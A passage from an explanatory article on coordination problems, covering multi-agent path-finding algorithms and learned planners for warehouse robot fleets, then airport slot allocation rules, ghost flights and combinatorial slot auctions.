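| LaCAM* | Yes, and in principle reports if there is none | Optimal only with unlimited time | Up to 1,000 robots in ten seconds, in 99 per cent of cases (Okumura) |

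The researchers used different maps, computers and time limits, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a fairer comparison, with one second to plan each step. Priority-based search and a faster, slightly suboptimal relative of conflict-based search could handle at most hundreds of robots in that time, even when they ignored conflicts beyond the next few steps. PIBT planned for 10,000 robots in a simulated sorting centre in less than 250 milliseconds, and for 800 robots on a map with only 819 free squares in under 20 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues knew of no other algorithm that could handle problems so large and so dense.

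For a few dozen robots in narrow corridors, where each wasted step matters a lot, conflict-based search is worth its computing time. For hundreds of robots with room to park, priority-based search finds routes nearly as good. For thousands, or for floors that are nearly full, the practical choices are PIBT and methods that improve its plans. The simplest way to improve them is to use whatever planning time is left. Jiang and colleagues spent the rest of each second replanning small groups of robots, which raised throughput on most of their maps but sometimes made congestion worse.

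PIBT also needs less information than the others. Conflict-based search needs the position and target of every robot in one place, whereas a robot that follows PIBT only has to settle its move with the robots around it. Zheng and colleagues describe PIBT as decentralised. It is close to being a protocol, and it would suit robots that lose contact with a central computer.

All five methods assume that the robots cooperate. Sharon and colleagues state this assumption and leave self-interested agents to other research. It is reasonable when a single company owns the fleet. Rival companies sharing a floor under PIBT could exaggerate how long their robots had been travelling, just as the firms at the crossing would label every parcel urgent. Penalties for false claims, for instance through charges for routes, could discourage this.

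## Warehouse fleets that run all day

The planners described so far stop once every robot has reached its target. That never happens in a warehouse, because a robot that delivers a shelf or a parcel immediately receives another job. Amazon has deployed a million mobile robots across more than 300 sites. A single operator usually controls all the robots on a floor, so a central planner can decide every move, but it has to make each decision in about a second, before later jobs are known.

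Researchers call this version of the problem lifelong MAPF. The collision rules stay the same, but each robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one. There is no final step, so the sum of costs and the makespan are no longer useful measures. Researchers use throughput instead, usually counted in destinations reached per time step.

### Planning over a rolling window

Most lifelong planners work with a rolling window, also called a rolling horizon. The planner computes the next *w* steps for every robot, the robots carry out the first *h*, and the planner then replans from their new positions and destinations. With *w* = 10 and *h* = 3, it replans every three steps and can revise the last seven steps of each plan. It prevents collisions only inside the window, which saves much computing time.

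The planner needs an estimate for the rest of each journey. Jiang and colleagues use the length of the shortest path from the robot's position at the end of the window to its destination. This is exact on an empty floor but leaves out queues, so the moves with the best estimates may lead straight into a jam.

Suppose 30 robots are crossing an open area towards two aisles, each of which admits one robot per step. The entrances are 15 steps away, and the route through the second aisle is six steps longer. The planner checks for collisions only ten steps ahead, so it finds none at either entrance and sends every robot to the first aisle. If they all arrive together, the first enters at once and the last waits 29 steps, for a total of 435 steps of waiting. Sending 12 of them through the second aisle would cut the total delay, including the extra travel, to 291 steps. By the time the entrance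 comes within the planner's ten-step window, the queue has formed and may already be blocking robots that are trying to leave.

A longer planning window helps up to a point. On one of their largest maps, Jiang and colleagues found that an elaborate window planner outperformed plain PIBT, which looks one step ahead, only when the window exceeded 15 steps. Longer windows also took more time to compute. Arita and Okumura found that throughput rose with the length of the plan and then levelled off. They suggest this is because robots reach their destinations and receive new ones before the later steps of a long plan matter.

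### The 2023 League of Robot Runners

Tests of path-finding programs used to be much easier than planning for a large warehouse. According to Jiang and colleagues, they usually involved at most 1,000 robots on a floor no more than half full, with one to five minutes to plan. The League of Robot Runners, an online competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, set harder tests in 2023. Its ten problems had up to 10,000 robots, and in the densest, robots filled 97.7 per cent of the free squares. Programs had one second to plan each step, and turning a robot by 90 degrees took a full step.

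The organisers scored each problem by dividing a team's throughput by the best throughput that any team achieved, so a perfect total was 10. Jiang and colleagues won the main track with 9.755, against 9.502 for the team in second place. Their program, WPPL (windowed parallel PIBT-LNS), works as follows:

1. It runs PIBT repeatedly to get a collision-free plan for the whole window, starting from whatever steps remain of the previous plan.
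2. It picks a small group of robots, deletes their paths and replans them one after another around everyone else.
3. If the new paths lower the estimated total cost, it keeps them. Otherwise it restores the old ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on several processors at once until the time runs out, and then the robots carry out the first few steps.

The repeated repair in steps 2 and 3 is called large neighbourhood search. Reusing the previous plan raised throughput by 29.9 per cent on a map with 600 robots and 73 per cent density, but by less than 5 per cent everywhere else.

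WPPL came within 3 per cent of the best result on nine of the ten problems. About four fifths of the points the team lost came from the tenth, where the floor was 97.7 per cent full. The team's best entry on that problem used PIBT without repair.

### Guidance graphs and disabled robots

WPPL often performed badly on large maps without further help. The table gives the number of tasks completed per step in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, with and without a guidance graph (a set of artificial travel costs, explained below).

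| Map and number of robots | Density | PIBT | WPPL | PIBT with guidance | WPPL with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, 100 | 12.2% | 2.21 | 3.20 | 1.83 | 3.08 |
| Random obstacles, 400 | 48.9% | 1.58 | 4.79 | 1.73 | 7.04 |
| Random obstacles, 800 | 97.7% | 1.34 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Video game, 4,000 | 9.3% | 2.01 | 1.18 | 3.54 | 5.45 |
| Warehouse, 8,000 | 20.7% | 10.37 | 5.89 | 30.07 | 31.34 |
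| Sorting centre, 10,000 | 18.4% | 10.20 | 10.19 | 29.99 | 39.34 |

On the warehouse map, WPPL without guidance completed little more than half as many tasks as PIBT, even though it starts from PIBT's plan and repairs it. Each repair shortened the estimated journeys, but the robots ended up in a worse jam in the middle of the warehouse. Jiang and colleagues think congestion makes the estimates less accurate, which causes more congestion.

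A guidance graph leaves the planner unchanged but changes the weights it uses to compare paths. Normally every move counts as one step. In a guidance graph, each move between neighbouring squares has its own weight, as does waiting on a square, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total. Jiang and colleagues started from a pattern of "highways" that gives some directions of travel lower weights than others. They then simulated the traffic, raised the weights where robots waited a lot, lowered them where the floor was idle, and kept each change that increased throughput. Like the toll on Pigou's narrow road, a higher weight steers traffic away from a congested route.

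On the warehouse map this nearly tripled PIBT's throughput and raised WPPL's more than fivefold. It did not help 100 robots on the small map, where there was little congestion to avoid and the detours only added time. Tuning by hand was also nearly impossible on the fullest map, where every square looked congested. There the team used a program that searches for good costs automatically, and PIBT then completed 1.72 tasks per step. This search was too slow for the large maps.

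Turning caused part of the trouble. When Jiang and colleagues let robots move in any direction without turning first, WPPL without guidance far outperformed PIBT on all three large maps in the table. A robot that must turn takes longer to get out of the way, so small conflicts grow into jams more easily. Simulations without turning remain common, and their results may be too optimistic for robots that have to turn.

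Extra robots can also greatly reduce throughput on the small map. With the best settings the team found for each fleet size, 400 robots completed 7.04 tasks per step, and 800 completed 1.72. Each of the 800 took an average of 465 steps per task on a map only 32 squares wide.

This suggested the crude remedy of disabling some robots. The program gives a disabled robot its current square as its destination and the lowest priority, so it stays put unless another robot pushes it aside. On the video-game map, throughput peaked when the team disabled 1,500 of the 4,000 robots at random. With all 4,000 active, it would have been 47 per cent lower. A simulation with only 2,500 robots on the map gave almost the same result, so the disabled robots hardly got in the way.

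On the two most crowded versions of the small map, the team instead disabled robots whose destinations lay in dead ends. Leaving them active would have cut throughput by 15.7 per cent with 600 robots and 51.8 per cent with 800. The competition counted only completed tasks, so it did not penalise leaving difficult ones undone. The same rule would amount to starvation in a warehouse, where a customer would be waiting for the item.

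### Learned priority orders

A planner can also reduce congestion by making better choices about which robots go first. Zheng and colleagues, from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, published a method for this in March 2026. It uses prioritized planning over a rolling window. Every five steps, it ranks all the robots again and plans 20 steps ahead. In the simple version, the planner draws several random rankings, plans with each, and keeps the one that gives the shortest paths and leaves the fewest robots without a path. In the learned version, a neural network proposes the rankings.

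The network receives each robot's shortest path to its next destinations and ranks the robots one at a time. Zheng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward was lower the farther the robots still had to travel. It also fell for every robot due to stand still for the next five steps and for every robot the planner could not find a path for. Training took up to four days on one graphics processor.

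The simulated tests of the method used two maps. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, with obstacles on 15.3 per cent of its squares. The other resembles a Symbotic warehouse, with narrow aisles and obstacles on 56.6 per cent. The table shows the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 steps, when every method had one second to plan.

| Method | Amazon map: 80 / 100 / 120 robots | Symbotic map: 80 / 100 / 120 robots |
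|---|---|---|
| Learned rankings | 31.80 / 28.84 / 25.56 | 18.38 / 15.38 / 11.31 |
| Random rankings | 30.85 / 25.92 / 21.74 | 16.51 / 11.39 / 8.21 |
| WPPL | 29.70 / 26.60 / 23.59 | 16.29 / 13.73 / 10.05 |
| Priority-based search | 22.13 / 4.92 / 3.37 | 20.83 / 14.04 / 1.76 |
| PIBT | 21.19 / 18.62 / 16.09 | 5.16 / 3.65 / 2.67 |

Learned rankings beat random ones by about 25 per cent on average across both maps, all three fleet sizes, and tests with one or five rankings per decision. Individual gains ranged from 3 to 80 per cent and were largest on crowded floors. The advantage over WPPL was smaller, between 7 and 13 per cent. Priority-based search beat the learned rankings by 13 per cent with 80 robots on the Symbotic map, and was slightly ahead on the Amazon map when there were few robots. Its performance collapsed with larger fleets because it could not finish its search within a second.

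An operator who can choose the fleet size would gain less than 25 per cent from learned rankings. Zheng and colleagues compared the methods when each had its best number of robots and window length. On the Amazon map, learned rankings completed 3,364 tasks, 6 per cent more than the 3,170 completed by random rankings, the next best method. On the Symbotic map, learned rankings led by 4 per cent, and the runner-up was priority-based search with 80 robots. Throughput on that map fell for every method once the fleet grew beyond a certain size, so past that point improving the planner was more useful than adding robots.

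MIT's announcement, *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, gives the 25 per cent as a gain over "traditional algorithms as well as a random search method", which is a broader claim than the paper makes. It quotes Zheng as saying that even a 2 or 3 per cent increase can have a huge impact in a giant warehouse, and it describes the system as still far from deployment. Symbotic funded the research. The largest fleets tested were small by warehouse standards. Trying 200 rankings per decision would take the current program about nine seconds, nearly all of it spent planning paths.

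One of the paper's side experiments supports the view that short-sighted decisions cause congestion. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of the network to maximise only the immediate reward of each decision. It learned faster than the full version but ended with lower throughput.

### Local guidance for 10,000 robots

Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance, a 2026 method by Arita and Okumura, gives each robot a short suggested path that steers it away from its neighbours. These suggestions change at every step, whereas a guidance graph keeps the same edge weights all day. The program finds a path of up to 20 steps for each robot, penalizing collisions with other robots' suggested paths but allowing them. It goes through the fleet twice so that robots planned early can react to those planned later. LaCAM then searches for a collision-free plan of about ten steps, and its PIBT component ranks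 the suggested square above the one nearest the destination. The robots carry out one step, and the rest of the plan becomes the starting point for the next round of suggestions.

On a warehouse map with up to 10,000 robots, the new method took less than a second per step and achieved about 30 per cent more throughput than PIBT. Priority-based search with a rolling window could not keep up with 2,000 robots on the same map. With 800 robots on a map with bottlenecks, the new method had 81 per cent higher throughput than priority-based search and needed 96 per cent less computing time.

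On a large warehouse map with corridors one square wide, Arita and Okumura's method did worse than a version of PIBT with guidance computed for the whole map. A robot can enter such a corridor before oncoming traffic at the far end comes within its 20-step window, and then meet that traffic head-on. Like Jiang and colleagues, Arita and Okumura also found that a better short plan does not always lead to better traffic. Throughput fell when they used spare computing time to improve the ten-step plans.

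The 30 per cent gain is hard to compare with the results from the League of Robot Runners. Arita and Okumura's robots do not need to turn, their destinations are spread randomly over the whole floor, and the comparisons use PIBT and WPPL without guidance graphs. Jiang and colleagues almost tripled PIBT's throughput on their own warehouse map with a guidance graph, so a well-tuned graph might match or beat the newer method. The newer method has the advantage of not needing to be tuned for each building.

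### DeepFleet

Amazon has records of real traffic that university researchers lack. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks that the company trained on the movements of robots in its warehouses. They are foundation models, general models that are trained once on a large dataset and then adapted to particular jobs. From the recent positions, headings, loads and destinations of the robots on a floor, they predict what the robots will do next. They can simulate the next minute of traffic by using each prediction as input for the one after it.

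The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they take into account. The robot-centric model, which Amazon trained on about five million robot-hours of data, predicts one robot's next action from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. The image-floor model represents the whole floor as a picture in which each robot is a pixel. The robot-floor and graph-floor models combine local and floor-wide information.

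Amazon tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of the training. One measure was congestion delay error. The calculation starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay share = (actual travel time − travel time if robots could pass through each other) / actual travel time

If a group of trips takes 100 hours and would have taken 80 without interference, the delay share is 20 per cent. Congestion delay error is the relative difference between the delay share in the model's simulation and the real share. If the real share is 20 per cent and the simulated share is 21 per cent, the error is 5 per cent.

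The robot-centric model had the lowest error, 3.4 per cent, with 97 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The robot-floor model had an error of 9.6 per cent and the graph-floor model 14.2 per cent. The image-floor model, the largest at 900 million parameters, had an error of 187 per cent, and its simulated robots jumped long distances from one second to the next. Amazon concluded that giving every robot a view of the entire floor is an inefficient use of parameters.

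A simulation with a low congestion delay error has the right amount of congestion, but the jams may be in the wrong places. The robot-centric model's simulated robots were on average 8.7 metres from the real robots' paths, even after adjusting for differences in timing. That may be accurate enough to warn that a floor is about to become congested, but choosing which robot to reroute requires more precision.

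The paper presents congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended applications of the models. Amazon went further in its public announcement, saying that DeepFleet will coordinate the robots' movements and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The announcement does not explain what the company compared DeepFleet with, on which floors, or whether the 10 per cent is a measurement or a forecast, and it gives no figure for throughput. If robots lost 20 per cent of their travel time to one another, as in the example above, and their routes stayed equally long, a 10 per cent cut would eliminate half the delay. That would be a large gain from traffic control alone, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing the actual share of travel time lost to delay.

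### How operators detect and clear jams

A planner that prevents every collision can still produce a jam. When Zheng and colleagues' program finds no collision-free plan in time, it makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide. This can leave them in a deadlock or a livelock, though Zheng and colleagues say this was uncommon in their tests.

The simplest way to detect a jam is to look for robots that are not moving. Zheng and colleagues' training reward counts robots whose next five planned steps are all waits. In Arita and Okumura's tests of priority-based search, a run counts as a failure once more than half the fleet has stopped. Neither rule distinguishes a slow queue from a deadlock. Checking for a closed loop of robots, each waiting for the next, is more specific, as Coffman and colleagues did for computer programs. But a loop on a warehouse floor need not be permanent, because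 the planner can send one of the robots another way if a free square is available.

To clear a jam, it often helps to start with the robots at its edge. In a simulation with 100 robots on the Symbotic map, Zheng and colleagues used random priority rankings for the first 29 planning rounds, which created a jam, and then switched to rankings from a trained network. Throughput began to recover about 15 rounds later, and most of the jam was gone by round 100. The network had given high priority to robots deep inside the jam and low priority to those near the aisle entrance. The robots near the entrance backed away from their own destinations, opening a path for the others. A rule that let the robot nearest the exit go first would have kept them where they were. However, this was a single run, and the network controlled the whole floor.

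Staff have to clear the jams that software cannot. According to MIT, a company may have to shut down the whole warehouse for hours after a jam or collision while staff sort it out. This is why operators accept some lost throughput to reduce the risk of deadlock.

Many jams start because a robot falls behind its plan. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) simulates such disturbances in an industrial fleet. In each planning cycle, a robot's status update has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Some robots start five seconds late, and each task has a 2 per cent chance that human interference stops the robot for two minutes. If 100 robots each took five minutes per task, the two-minute stops alone would keep almost one robot standing still at any moment, on average.

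The safe response to a delay is to keep the planned order. If the plan has robot A crossing a square before robot B, B waits until A has crossed, however late A is. This prevents collisions and deadlocks if the original plan was sound, but one stopped robot can hold up a long chain of others. Letting B go first avoids the wait but can cause a deadlock. If A has stopped just outside a one-lane aisle, B can safely come through from the other end as long as A leaves it room to get out. If A has already entered, B will meet it head-on. A program that changes the order therefore has to check each change for circular waits.

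The main new feature of the 2026 League of Robot Runners competition is that simulated robots may fail to carry out a planned move on time because of mechanical or communication problems (Chen Zhe, 2026, *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*, call for entries). In one of the three tracks, the organisers supply the planner and the task assignments, and teams design only the rules for handling delays. The previous edition, in 2024 and 2025, attracted 1,513 submissions from 50 teams. Entries for 2026 closed on 22 July, with results due on 7 August.

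### Several vendors on one floor

Many warehouses buy forklifts from one company and shelf carriers from another, so their robots differ in size and speed. The mixed fleet in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* consists of forklifts, robots with arms, and low shelf carriers of the type that Amazon acquired with Kiva Systems. A loaded forklift measures 2.1 by 1.2 metres, more than four times the floor area of an empty shelf carrier, which is 0.76 metres on each side. Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) usually assumes that every robot fills one grid square, which isn't true of such a fleet. If the squares are big enough for forklifts, most of the space goes unused when a carrier occupies one. If they are small, a forklift covers several at once and sweeps across others when it turns.

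Robots from different vendors usually have separate control software instead of one shared planner, and each program treats the other vendor's robots as unidentified obstacles. Two fleets can then block each other in an aisle even though each has a deadlock-free plan for its own robots.

German industry associations for car makers and machinery makers developed the VDA 5050 standard, which lets one planner direct vehicles from several vendors. It defines a common language between the vehicles and a central control system. The control system sends each vehicle a route as a list of points and connections, and releases it one stretch at a time. The vehicle reports its position, battery level and faults in a standard format.

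VDA 5050 standardises the messages but leaves the control system to decide which vehicle goes first and how to prevent deadlock. Releasing routes in stretches can create the conditions for deadlock, because a vehicle keeps the stretch it occupies while it waits for the next, and the control system normally cannot take back a released stretch without cancelling the order. If the control system releases one square at a time to four vehicles at a crossing, they can deadlock as the robots at the warehouse crossing did. To prevent this, it has to release the whole crossing to one vehicle at a time or check before each release that every vehicle can still get out.

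Open-RMF, an open-source system for buildings such as hospitals, leaves each vendor's control software in place. Each fleet publishes its planned routes to a shared schedule. When two routes conflict, the fleets propose alternatives and the system picks a combination that works. Open-RMF is closer to a protocol than to a central planner, and it depends on how much control the vendors allow. Some fleets accept new routes, some can only be paused and restarted, and some only report their robots' positions. Other fleets can plan around one that only reports positions. If robots from two of these report-only fleets meet in a narrow corridor, the system cannot make either robot back up.

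## Airport slots allotted by the season

Robots from two vendors can block each other in a corridor because nobody controls both fleets. Rival airlines at a full airport have the same problem, and they settle it months in advance. An independent coordinator gives each airline slots for the coming season, each a permission to land or take off at a given time on a given day. Airlines pay nothing for this first allocation, and an airline keeps a slot if it used it enough the year before. Economists have argued since the late 1970s that auctions would put slots to better use, but governments have rarely tried them.

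Slots govern only the timetable. On the day, air traffic controllers decide the order of landings and separately ration them when bad weather cuts capacity.

### Declared capacity and coordinated airports

Most countries with full airports follow the *Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines* (2020), which the trade bodies of airports (ACI), airlines (IATA) and slot coordinators (WWACG) maintain together. National law takes precedence, and the EU and the UK have slot regulations with much the same rules. The guidelines sort airports into three levels. A Level 1 airport generally has enough capacity for everyone. A Level 2 airport may become congested at certain hours, and a facilitator persuades airlines to move a few flights. At a Level 3 or "coordinated" airport, demand far exceeds capacity, the airport cannot expand soon, and persuasion has failed. Every flight there needs a slot, apart from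 exceptions such as humanitarian flights.

The airports' association ACI (2026) counted 214 coordinated airports in summer 2026, up from about 170 in 2015. These airports handle more than 40 per cent of the world's air traffic.

Before each season, the airport or another responsible body declares the airport's capacity, the number of flights the coordinator may schedule. The tightest limit among runways, aircraft parking, terminals, airspace and noise sets this number. If the runway can handle 45 flights an hour but the terminal can handle passengers from only 40, the declared capacity is 40. The choice also trades flights against punctuality, because delays grow steeply near capacity. An airport that declares the most its runway can handle on a perfect day will have long queues after even a small disturbance.

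In 2000, Congress exempted certain flights from the cap at New York's LaGuardia airport, so the cap no longer limited total traffic. Airlines added hundreds of exempt flights, and within months LaGuardia was causing a large share of all flight delays in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, restored a limit and held a lottery for the extra flights.

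### The twice-yearly process

Coordinators allot slots twice a year, for a summer season from late March to late October and a winter season that covers the rest of the year. The dates below are for summer 2027 and come partly from ACL (2026), the company of about 40 people that coordinates British airports and several abroad.

1. By 14 September 2026, the coordinator sends each airline a list of the slots it has earned the right to keep. Airlines have until 1 October to dispute it.
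2. By 8 October, airlines request the slots they want, including changes to old ones.
3. The coordinator grants the old slots that airlines want to keep unchanged. The remaining slots and any new capacity form a pool. Half the pool goes to new entrants, if enough of them apply, and half to everyone else.
4. In November, airlines receive their allocations and then meet the world's coordinators at a conference, where they swap and retime slots.
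5. By a deadline in mid-January 2027, airlines must return any series of slots they do not intend to fly. An airline that deliberately returns a series later gets lower priority in the allocation for summer 2028. The slots it still holds at the end of 31 January count in the test for keeping them.

The conference addresses a problem that resembles deadlock. A flight between two coordinated airports needs a take-off slot at one and a landing slot at the other, and different coordinators usually allot them. An airline that has one slot keeps it while waiting for the other, and the airline holding that other slot does the same. With everyone present, airlines can settle a whole chain of swaps at once, and the guidelines allow any number of airlines to join a swap.

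The right to keep old slots is called historic precedence, historic rights or grandfather rights. It applies to a series, which is a set of at least five slots at about the same time on the same weekday in one season. Under the 80/20 or "use it or lose it" rule, an airline that operates at least 80 per cent of a series can have it again in the next equivalent season, and this can continue indefinitely. If the airline falls short, the series goes back to the pool. The coordinator may not take a historic slot away to make room for a newcomer.

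The new-entrant share therefore helps only where slots come free. Suppose a full airport has 1,000 slots a day and airlines keep 990 of them. New entrants can expect five of the other ten, enough for two daily return flights. According to a summary by IATA, the airlines' association, a revised rule counts an airline as a new entrant if it would hold fewer than seven slots a day at the airport, up from a threshold of five. An airline can build up to three daily return flights with this help, a small base from which to challenge a carrier with hundreds.

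To prevent a newcomer from collecting slots just to sell them, the guidelines bar airlines from transferring newly allotted slots until they have used them for two equivalent seasons. When several airlines still want the same slot, the coordinator weighs factors such as time on the waiting list, competition, connections and the environment, in no fixed order. The coordinator is a central planner that follows mostly fixed rules but has a little discretion.

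### Flying nearly empty aircraft to keep a slot

The 80/20 rule stops airlines from hoarding slots they do not use, but it can also make it worthwhile to fly at a loss. Suppose an airline had a series of Monday landing slots and a matching series of take-off slots at Heathrow. The 2026 summer season lasted 30 weeks, so the airline had to fly on at least 24 Mondays to keep both series for the next summer, and could cancel six. By mid-August it had used all six cancellations, and demand collapsed. Each of the ten remaining return trips would cost £80,000 to fly and bring in £20,000.

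Cancelling all ten would save the airline £600,000, but it would lose both series from the next summer onward. In *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport*, a ruling on slot rules at another London airport, the High Court judge Johnson (2026) cites evidence that one weekly slot at Heathrow for one season is worth £812,000. The two series are therefore worth about £1.6 million, so the airline flies. It would cancel only if the loss on each trip passed £162,400. At an airport where the two series were worth £300,000, it would cancel. The rule thus causes the most waste where slots are most valuable, which is usually where other airlines have the best use for them.

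The airline can instead cut fares to fill the seats, or let another airline fly the slots, since the original holder keeps the historic rights under the guidelines. It can also claim that it had a good reason not to fly, such as closed airspace, severe weather or a strike, but low demand does not count.

### Evidence from the pandemic waivers

In early 2020 demand for flights collapsed worldwide, and airlines reported flying nearly empty aircraft to protect their slots. The EU suspended the slot-use rule within weeks, and other authorities did the same. Rules then returned in stages. According to Johnson, the UK required airlines to use 50 per cent of a slot series in 2021/22 and 70 per cent in 2022/23 before returning to 80 per cent.

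The number of "ghost flights" the rule caused is uncertain, because nobody records why an airline runs a flight. The UK government told Parliament that 14,472 international flights left British airports between March 2020 and September 2021 with at least 90 per cent of their seats empty. The UK had suspended the slot rule throughout that period, so these flights must have had other purposes, such as carrying freight or collecting stranded passengers, although campaigners cited the number against the rule.

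In December 2021, Lufthansa's chief executive said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. EU rules then required airlines to use at least 50 per cent of their slots to keep them. The European Commission replied that traffic was well above half its 2019 level and that airlines could apply for exemptions. Ryanair said Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply. The 18,000 figure was a forecast by a company that wanted a lower threshold, and it probably included flights with a fair number of passengers.

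The UK's Department for Transport maintains that relief from the rule reduced ghost flights. RPC (2026), a committee that reviews the evidence behind British regulations, reports that the department put the net benefit of one such recent change at £279 million. The worked example above suggests that the effect is real, but its size depends on estimates of what airlines would otherwise have done.

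The waivers also put newcomers at a disadvantage. While established airlines kept slots they were not using, coordinators lent some of those slots to other airlines for a season. Some of the borrowers flew them often enough in winter 2021 to pass the test, but many airports could not give them historic rights because the previous holders still had those rights (WASB, 2022). WASB, the board that oversees the slot guidelines, asked coordinators to give these airlines extra priority the next winter, but only for whatever slots were left.

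In 2026 the UK tried a narrower form of relief. War between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and airlines faced higher fuel prices, longer routes and weaker demand. Ministers let each airline hand back up to 10 per cent of its slots at an airport for the summer season, and the same for the winter, without losing its historic rights to them. The airline had to give passengers at least 14 days' notice. Ministers had planned to bar coordinators from reallocating the returned slots, but dropped the ban after airports objected. By 7 July, 29 airlines had returned 3,322 slots.

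Gatwick Airport sued. Its chief executive said that airlines would return their least profitable slots whether or not fuel was short, and that the airport would lose between £28 million and £46 million. The ordinary exemptions excuse cancellations caused by an actual fuel shortage, but not those caused by high fuel prices. Johnson dismissed the case on 9 July, mostly on procedural grounds concerning how ministers had consulted and used their powers, so the ruling does not settle whether the relief was good policy.

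### Why slots suit package bidding

An auction would make a usage test unnecessary, since an airline would pay for a slot whether or not it flew. But slots are hard to auction one by one, because a take-off slot is worth little without a matching landing slot at the destination.

Suppose one airport is selling an 8 a.m. take-off slot and another a 10 a.m. landing slot. Airline A values the pair at £100,000 but has no use for either slot alone. Airline B wants only the take-off slot, for a flight to an uncongested airport, and values it at £60,000. Airline C wants only the landing slot and values it at £30,000. The best outcome gives A both slots, because £100,000 is more than the combined £90,000 that B and C would get from them.

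In separate auctions, A has to guess how to split its money. If it bids £50,000 for each slot, it loses the take-off slot to B and wins a landing slot it cannot use. The two slots then produce £60,000 of value instead of £100,000. If A foresees this and stays out, B and C win, and the total is £90,000. Like a dining philosopher who has bought only one fork, A risks paying for something that is useless to it alone. Auction theorists call this the exposure problem.

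Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin proposed a solution in *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation* (1982). In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on packages, and they pay only if they get the whole package. Their design worked as follows:

1. Each airline submits sealed bids for packages of slots. It can attach conditions, such as "at most one of these two packages" or "this package only if I also win that one".
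2. A computer picks the set of bids with the highest total value that does not use any slot more often than capacity allows.
3. The computer then calculates a price for each slot. A winner pays the sum of the prices of the slots in its package, which is never more than it bid.
4. Airlines can trade slots afterwards to correct any mistakes.

In the example, the computer compares A's £100,000 with the combined £90,000 from B and C and gives A both slots. The losers should be able to see from the prices why they lost, so the take-off slot must cost at least £60,000 and the landing slot at least £30,000. Together the slots can cost at most the £100,000 that A bid, so A pays between £90,000 and £100,000.

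Sometimes no such prices exist. Suppose three airlines each offer £10,000 for a different pair out of three slots. Only one of them can win, and one slot is left over. If the unsold slot is free, each slot in the winning pair must be priced at £10,000 or more to explain why the losing bid that included it failed. The winner would then owe at least £20,000, twice its bid. The 1982 design used approximate prices in these cases, so some losers might see prices they would have been willing to pay.

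Step 2 is NP-hard, like optimal route planning for robots. Modern software handles many large cases well, and one airport receives a modest number of bids.

Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin tested the package auction on volunteers. Each volunteer knew what various packages were worth to them in cash, and earned the difference between that value and the price. Other groups used a rival design, which sold each slot in a separate sealed-bid auction and then opened a resale market. The package auction captured more of the possible gains from trade and left less for resale to correct.

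Unlike the volunteers, whose values did not depend on who won the other slots, an airline cares a great deal whether its main competitor gets the slot next to its own. The design is also not strategyproof. Suppose A valued the pair at only £80,000, so that B and C ought to win. B and C have to outbid A jointly, and each would like the other to pay most of the price. If B offers £50,000 and C offers £25,000, A wins with £80,000. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a different way of charging winners, would remove the temptation to bid low but have other weaknesses.

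### The New York plan of 2008

The most ambitious attempt to auction slots was in New York, where flight caps had expired or were about to, and delays were severe in the summer of 2007. Ball, Donohue and Hoffman (2003), in *Auctions for the Safe, Efficient and Equitable Allocation of Airspace System Resources*, had already argued that the United States should define slots as property and auction them. In October 2008 the FAA issued final rules for LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark.

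Most slots would have stayed with their current holders on ten-year leases. Each airline would have kept its first 20 daily slots at each airport. Over five years the FAA would have taken back 15 per cent of the rest at LaGuardia and 10 per cent at Kennedy and Newark, and auctioned them. An airline with 120 daily slots at LaGuardia would have lost 15 of them, or three a year, and could have bid to get them back. The FAA scheduled the first auction for 12 January 2009.

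Airlines and the Port Authority, which runs the three airports, sued, arguing that the FAA could regulate the use of airspace but had no authority to sell it. The FAA argued that a slot was government property, which it could lease like a building. In September the GAO, Congress's audit office, had concluded that the agency lacked this power. On 8 December a federal appeals court put the rules on hold. Congress barred spending on the auctions in March 2009, and the new administration withdrew the rules that October. The court never ruled on whether the FAA had the authority to auction slots, and no airline ever placed a bid, so the plan shows the legal and political obstacles to such an auction but not how well one would work.

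The United States did hold one smaller sale. When Delta and US Airways exchanged slots in 2011, the government required them to give up 24 slot pairs at LaGuardia and Reagan National in Washington. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) describes the bundled sale of these pairs as a rare competitive slot auction in the country. Only new entrants and airlines with few slots could bid. JetBlue paid $72 million for 16 pairs and WestJet $17.6 million for eight. The sale avoided a dispute like the one in 2008 because the airlines had agreed to it as a condition of their deal.

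### The Guangzhou auction of 2015

In two trials at the end of 2015, China's aviation regulator allotted some new slots at Shanghai Pudong by lottery and auctioned others at Guangzhou. The auction sold three-year rights to nine pairs of slots for about 550 million yuan, then roughly $85 million.

That is about 61 million yuan per pair. If an airline used its pair every day with 160-seat aircraft, the slots cost about 174 yuan ($27) per seat, a high price for domestic flights. The auction showed that airlines would pay for new capacity if the law allowed the sale. But it covered only new slots, and nine pairs are too few to show how an auction would change competition at the airport. China has since gone back mainly to administrative allocation.

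### Secondary trading at Heathrow

Heathrow has had a market in slots for much longer, though the sellers are airlines. The slot regulation allows airlines to exchange slots one for one, and in 1999 the High Court accepted exchanges that involved money. A buyer typically swaps a nearly worthless late-evening slot for a good one and adds cash. In 2008, when a treaty opened Heathrow to more American airlines, Continental paid $209 million for four pairs. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for a single early-morning pair in 2016, and in 2017 SAS sold two pairs for a total of $75 million.

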